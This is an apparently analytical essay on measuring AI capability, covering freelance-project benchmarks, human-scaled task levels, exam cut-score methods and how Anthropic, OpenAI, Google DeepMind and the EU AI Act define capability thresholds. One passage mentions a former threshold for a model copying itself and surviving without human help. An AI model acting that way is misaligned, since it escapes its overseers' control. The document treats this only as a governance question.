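In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often judges considered the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

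Fable's freelance score is nearly twice GPT-6 Astra's, although they are only 5 points apart on the Epoch index. A client deciding whether to hand over a project would learn much more from the freelance figures, which also describe real work, with fewer of the simplifications that automatic scoring requires.

To pass a project in this index, an agent has to match a professional's work, so its score depends on how good that professional was. The maximum score is 100%, but human parity is much lower. A second freelancer of equal skill would match or beat the first on about half the projects, or more if judges called many of them ties. A score of 41.3% is therefore closer to the professionals' level than it looks.

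The percentage applies to freelance work in general only if the projects are representative of it. Weighting the projects by price wouldn't necessarily account for how hard they are for AI. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, another test built from paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's chance of success.

### Putting task levels on a human scale

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to combine the two interpretations. They start with ADeLe, a set of rubrics that rate a task's demands on 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. The levels run from 0 to 5 and above. A language model applies the rubrics to each question without seeing how any AI system answered it. This part is criterion-referenced because each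 level describes what the task requires.

The trouble is that levels on different rubrics aren't comparable. Level 3 in spatial reasoning might be something most adults can manage, while level 3 in chemistry might require a degree. Romero and colleagues therefore tie each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B is the base of the scale, which sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. If 1% of people can solve an item and B is 10, then:

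L = −log₁₀(0.01) = 2

An item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, and one that 0.1% can solve is at level 3. (The original ADeLe convention adds half a level, and one of the paper's equations still uses it.)

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. The questions come from several existing tests, such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. In one PISA question, pupils work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. The prompt includes the question, the success rate and a description of the pupils, and tells the model to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health.

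Romero and colleagues used these estimates to check whether a base of 10 suits every ability. For each ability, they took the questions where it was the main demand, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level, and fitted a line through the averages. The slope of the line gives the base, B. The last column below follows from B, since four steps divide the success rate by B⁴.

| Ability | Fitted base B | How many times rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 |
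|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | about 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17.19 | about 87,000 |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | *10,000* |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.70 | about 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | about 670 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | about 9 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | about 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | about 2.5 |

If these figures are even roughly right, comparing a system's raw ADeLe levels across abilities is badly misleading, because moving up four levels means almost nothing in spatial reasoning but an enormous amount in attention.

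The fits are unreliable, though. Each line goes through at most five averages, and the one for social cognition slopes the wrong way, so harder questions appear easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to too few questions at the higher levels. The base also doesn't account for where each line starts. With a base of 1.26, the formula alone predicts that about 79% of people can solve a level 1 spatial item, whereas the fitted line implies fewer than 3%.

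### Can a language model estimate how the world would do?

Romero and colleagues tested the estimates by giving five language models the success rates of a subgroup, such as younger people or pupils in one country, and asking for the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points.

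The paper compares these errors with a simple baseline, which assumes that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup. The baseline's average error is 0.068 on ICAR and 0.129 on TIMSS. The language models cut the error by roughly half on ICAR but barely reduced it on TIMSS, where three of the five did worse than the baseline. They also made the order of difficulty less accurate. The subgroups' own success rates had an average correlation of 0.83 with those of the full TIMSS sample, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models' estimates.

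The correlation was about 0.59 in one group of countries, including the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in another, including Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably with cultural distance, not at random. Even if they are right, the failures are a particular worry for a world scale because most people live far from the countries where the method worked.

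More importantly, the tests only extrapolated from a subgroup to a larger sample that included it, whereas the scale depends on extrapolating from a sample to the world's population. The main ICAR sample had an average age of 26, and about three-quarters of its members were in the United States. When the language models estimated how the whole world would do on ICAR, one model's answers differed from the sample's results by 17 points on average and another's by 34. The two models' estimates must therefore have differed by at least about 17 points on average, and there is no world sample to show which was closer.

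Small errors in the estimated success rate also matter much more for hard items. Estimating 54% when the true rate is 50% hardly changes the level, but estimating 5% when the true rate is 1% lowers it from 2 to 1.3. The average error in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of accuracy at the top of the scale, where the strongest AI systems are likely to be.

### Is the scale circular?

Romero and colleagues argue that comparing AI with humans on a scale built from human performance isn't circular, though it may look so. Similarly, we could take the average length of a human foot as a unit and use it to measure individual feet and other objects, because the choice of unit doesn't determine how long an object is.

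I think this answers the charge of circular logic, but it doesn't make the scale independent of people.

The foot works as a unit because people could already compare lengths directly, by laying one object beside another. They cannot compare spatial reasoning with chemistry in this way. On this scale, two tasks are at the same level if equally few people can do them. So although the rubrics are criterion-referenced, the comparison between abilities is norm-referenced, with humanity as the norm group.

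That norm group also changes as schooling spreads and populations age, so the scale stays fixed only if its makers define the group as of a particular date, much as governments fixed the length of the foot. The prompt does this by specifying the world in 2025. It also counts everyone, including babies and people with dementia, which Romero and colleagues acknowledge makes "human-level" easier for an AI system to reach.

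The share of people who can do a task may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator can do it instantly. Romero and colleagues point to evidence that people and language models tend to fail on the same items when researchers choose a good measure of difficulty. Where that holds, a level can help predict what a system will do, but evaluators would have to check whether it holds for each ability separately.

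The foot analogy leaves out the role of language models in building the scale. They rate the tasks and estimate how people would do, and evaluators then use the results to grade language models. This is like measuring feet in one town and asking a shoemaker to guess the world average. A random sample of 5,000 people could test the models' estimates for moderately hard items, since about 50 people should solve an item at level 2 on a base-10 scale. At level 5, where one person in 100,000 succeeds, probably no one in the sample would solve the item.

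## Are the capability thresholds in AI governance absolute standards?

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards or other action. It works like the cut score on an exam, because someone has to decide whether a model is above or below it. Few current thresholds are purely absolute. Most describe a dangerous capability, but define it partly by comparison with human specialists, the pace of research before AI sped it up, or other AI models.

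### How testers choose a cut score

Testers usually ask a panel of judges. In the method William Angoff described in 1971, each judge imagines a person who is only just good enough to pass, then estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The judge's cut score is the sum of those chances. On a five-question test it might be:

0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.2

Nobody can score 3.2, so a candidate would need four correct answers. If a second judge's estimates add up to 2.6, the two totals average 2.9 and three correct answers are enough.

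Two other methods use the same imagined person. In Leo Nedelsky's 1954 method, the judge crosses out the answers to each multiple-choice question that this person would recognise as wrong, and assumes the person guesses among the rest. In Robert Ebel's 1972 method, judges sort the questions by relevance and difficulty, then decide what share of each group the person should get right.

Nedelsky's method tends to give lower cut scores. With four possible answers, the chance of a correct guess can only be a quarter, a third, a half or 1, so a judge who would have said 0.8 has to choose between a half and certainty. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, warns that on an easy test this leads to a standard of either an unrealistic 100% or a very generous 50%. Suppose the first judge above leaves one wrong answer standing on three of the questions and two on the others:

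3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 2.2

The cut score falls by a full point, although the judge's opinion of the borderline candidate hasn't changed.

In 1976, Andrew and Hecht had the same eight judges set the passing score for a 180-question exam using both Ebel's and Nedelsky's methods. Ebel's method gave a passing score of 69%, and Nedelsky's gave 46%. Gene Glass roughly estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the first standard and 63% under the second.

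### Are cut scores arbitrary?

Glass concluded in *Standards and Criteria* that cut-off scores on tests are arbitrary, and that changes in performance are a safer guide. A school can find out whether its pupils read better than last year without deciding how well they should read. Glass also showed that a standard can look absolute when it is based on how other people perform. California had an exam that let 16-year-olds leave school early, and its "criterion" was the median score of graduating seniors.

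James Popham replied that choosing a cut score takes judgment but doesn't have to be capricious. Others added that a flawed standard is better than none if someone has to decide anyway. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) argue similarly in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* that society has to decide who may practise medicine, and that a panel turns that policy into a number because there is no real boundary to discover. The profession's rules therefore require testers to document how they chose and trained the judges, and how far the judges agreed.

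Shepard accepts this defence only where people would make pass-fail decisions even without the test, and where the benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying people. Careful procedure also doesn't help much near the pass mark, where people who just pass are almost indistinguishable from people who just fail.

Shepard also thinks that norms are hard to keep out of absolute standards. What we expect a doctor to know depends on what other doctors have learned. Pass rates can also influence standards. The board that licensed American landscape architects switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because it wanted more candidates to pass. Georgia discarded its standard for new teachers when too few passed during a teacher shortage. The professional rules that Cizek and colleagues reproduce forbid licensing boards from adjusting a pass mark to control how many people pass.

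This temptation is stronger for AI developers because they write their own thresholds, judge their own models against them, and lose money if the result delays a release.

### What current thresholds compare

| Threshold | Described capability | Human comparison | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | None | None |
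| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Lets a well-resourced team develop them | Replaces world-leading specialists | None |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Automates or greatly speeds up research | Replaces all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress without AI | None |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement ("High") | Speeds up OpenAI's research | A mid-career research engineer for every researcher | None |
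| Google DeepMind, AI research | Automates or greatly speeds up research | Any Google team working on improving AI, or the historical pace of progress | None |
| EU AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" | None | None | The most advanced models |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to an absolute standard in its first threshold, which covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. These people are the model's users, so nobody has to rank the model against them. But the policy gives no figure for "significantly", so the company still has to choose the cut score.

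School examiners have the same difficulty. *What do I have to do to get the grade?* (Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2025) quotes an official description of a middling grade in GCSE mathematics, an exam English pupils take at about 16. One requirement is to "interpret and communicate information effectively", which could describe a wide range of pupils. The paper argues that no one can specify criteria completely because language is too limited. Examiners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland set grade boundaries by weighing several kinds of evidence, so a pupil can't look up the standard in any single document.

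Anthropic moved the same way in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an overall case that a model is far enough from a threshold, partly because its best tests changed so often. This is more flexible, but harder for outsiders to check. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but admitted that such decisions were "more subjective than we would like".

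OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. For self-improvement, the "High" threshold is described by comparison with a human. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer". The baseline is how those researchers worked in 2024.

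Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a similar mix. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The biological and cyber thresholds instead refer to the additional harm a model's help would be expected to cause.

Fixing the date of a human comparison matters because the people keep changing. OpenAI's researchers now work with AI tools, so if the company compared each model with their current productivity, the baseline would rise as the models improved. Anthropic deals with this in its threshold for novel weapons by considering which specialists a team would have needed with only the best AI of 2023. Shepard defended the California pass mark in a similar way. It was based on a norm group, but that group was a representative sample of seniors, so the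 mark stayed fixed regardless of who else took the exam that day.

### Has Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold?

Anthropic has two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, normal progress is a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency each year, or ninefold in all:

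normal year = 3 × 3 = 9

doubled pace = 9 × 9 = 81

The baseline has changed within months. In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In the July version, which gives no dates, the company compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The expected pace is an estimate of something that never happened, so it is harder to check than a record of past years.

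The July revision also excludes cases in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools kept it steady, the tools have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

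*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened next. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. The next day, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

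In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. That can't make much difference to the danger, and the estimates are surely less precise than that. Anthropic sensibly suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder safeguards. Acting on forecasts also gives the company time to prepare, but the public can't check this forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the forecast covers or how much acceleration it predicts from them.

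### The EU AI Act's two definitions

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is a purely relative standard, with other AI models as the norm group. But the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold is fixed, and a company can usually estimate before training whether its model will exceed it.

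Training compute does not always reflect how a company compares with the leaders. A company that trains a mediocre model inefficiently may cross the compute threshold while remaining far behind them, and one with better methods may match them without crossing it.

Time makes the mismatch worse. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a ninth in two years:

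10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

A new model could then do everything that a model at the threshold could do two years earlier, but the presumption would not apply to it. Read literally, the definition might also exclude it, because the most advanced models would have become more capable. The new model would still be as useful to a criminal as the older one was.

The Act has ways to correct such errors. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology develops. The fixed threshold therefore works best as an easy first screen, with officials making the harder judgments afterwards.

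### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers' thresholds mostly don't mention competitors, but their responses to crossing one sometimes do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

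Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a clear lead with a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival lacks strong safety measures, which seems at least as likely as the other two situations. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to doing so.

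OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since protecting a model achieves less if criminals can already use an equally capable one that is unprotected. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and their safeguards could weaken together. Similarly, a medical board could keep its pass mark but let failed candidates practise whenever a neighbouring state had licensed someone worse. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company relies heavily on the risk that others already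 pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and its report must still acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms.

### From a test score to a threshold

Deciding whether a test result means that a model has crossed a capability threshold takes considerable judgment. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators published in 2025 and which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used in their model reports that year. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. A test-taker gets credit for a question only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, outperforming 94% of the experts.

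The percentile sounds alarming and the percentage sounds like a fail. The scoring rule explains some of the contrast. Suppose each question had five statements, and a test-taker's chance of judging each one correctly was independent of the others:

0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

Under these assumptions, a model could double the experts' score by judging 85% of statements correctly instead of 74%. This advantage is real, but smaller than a reader would infer from either headline figure.

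The three companies treated the test as one piece of evidence among several, and none of their thresholds refers to a percentile among virologists. Anthropic's refers to how much a model helps someone with basic training, so the relevant measure is:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The test measures neither rate. Even a model that outranks every expert would add little if novices didn't know what to ask it or lacked the hands-on skill to follow its advice. A lower-ranked model could add more if it helped with the one step where novices usually fail. Safeguards also matter because a model that refuses dangerous requests gives less help than its score would lead people to expect. Researchers can better estimate how much a model helps by giving novices harmless stand-in tasks and comparing those who have the model with those who don't.

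Because this evidence is slow to collect, developers often act before they have it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in its upcoming Astra model. Acting before the capability is confirmed effectively lowers the threshold. Testers do the same when they move a cut score to avoid the more harmful kind of mistake, which in this case is probably missing a dangerous model.

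### Fixed or relative lines?

A fixed threshold lets people compare this year's decision with last year's, and a developer can't avoid its requirements by pointing to a rival. But whoever sets the threshold may set it at the wrong level. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 it decided that the level of ability it had first chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. That may have been right, but when a company benefits from changing its own threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

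Relative thresholds can be set without predicting which capability level will be dangerous, and they still work when the old tests have become too easy for new models. They suit rules about the pace of development better than rules about weapons, because a weapon is just as deadly when rival models can also help build it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, outlines legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without people. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A change in capability would trigger the wait, and Glass trusted evidence of change more than absolute standards.

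If a new model triggers a waiting period only when it is "much stronger" than its predecessor, a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. Suppose "much stronger" meant 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a company built models that scored 174, 180 and 186. Neither step would trigger a wait, although the total gain of 12 points is most of a year's progress at the recent rate. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period, instead of with its predecessor.
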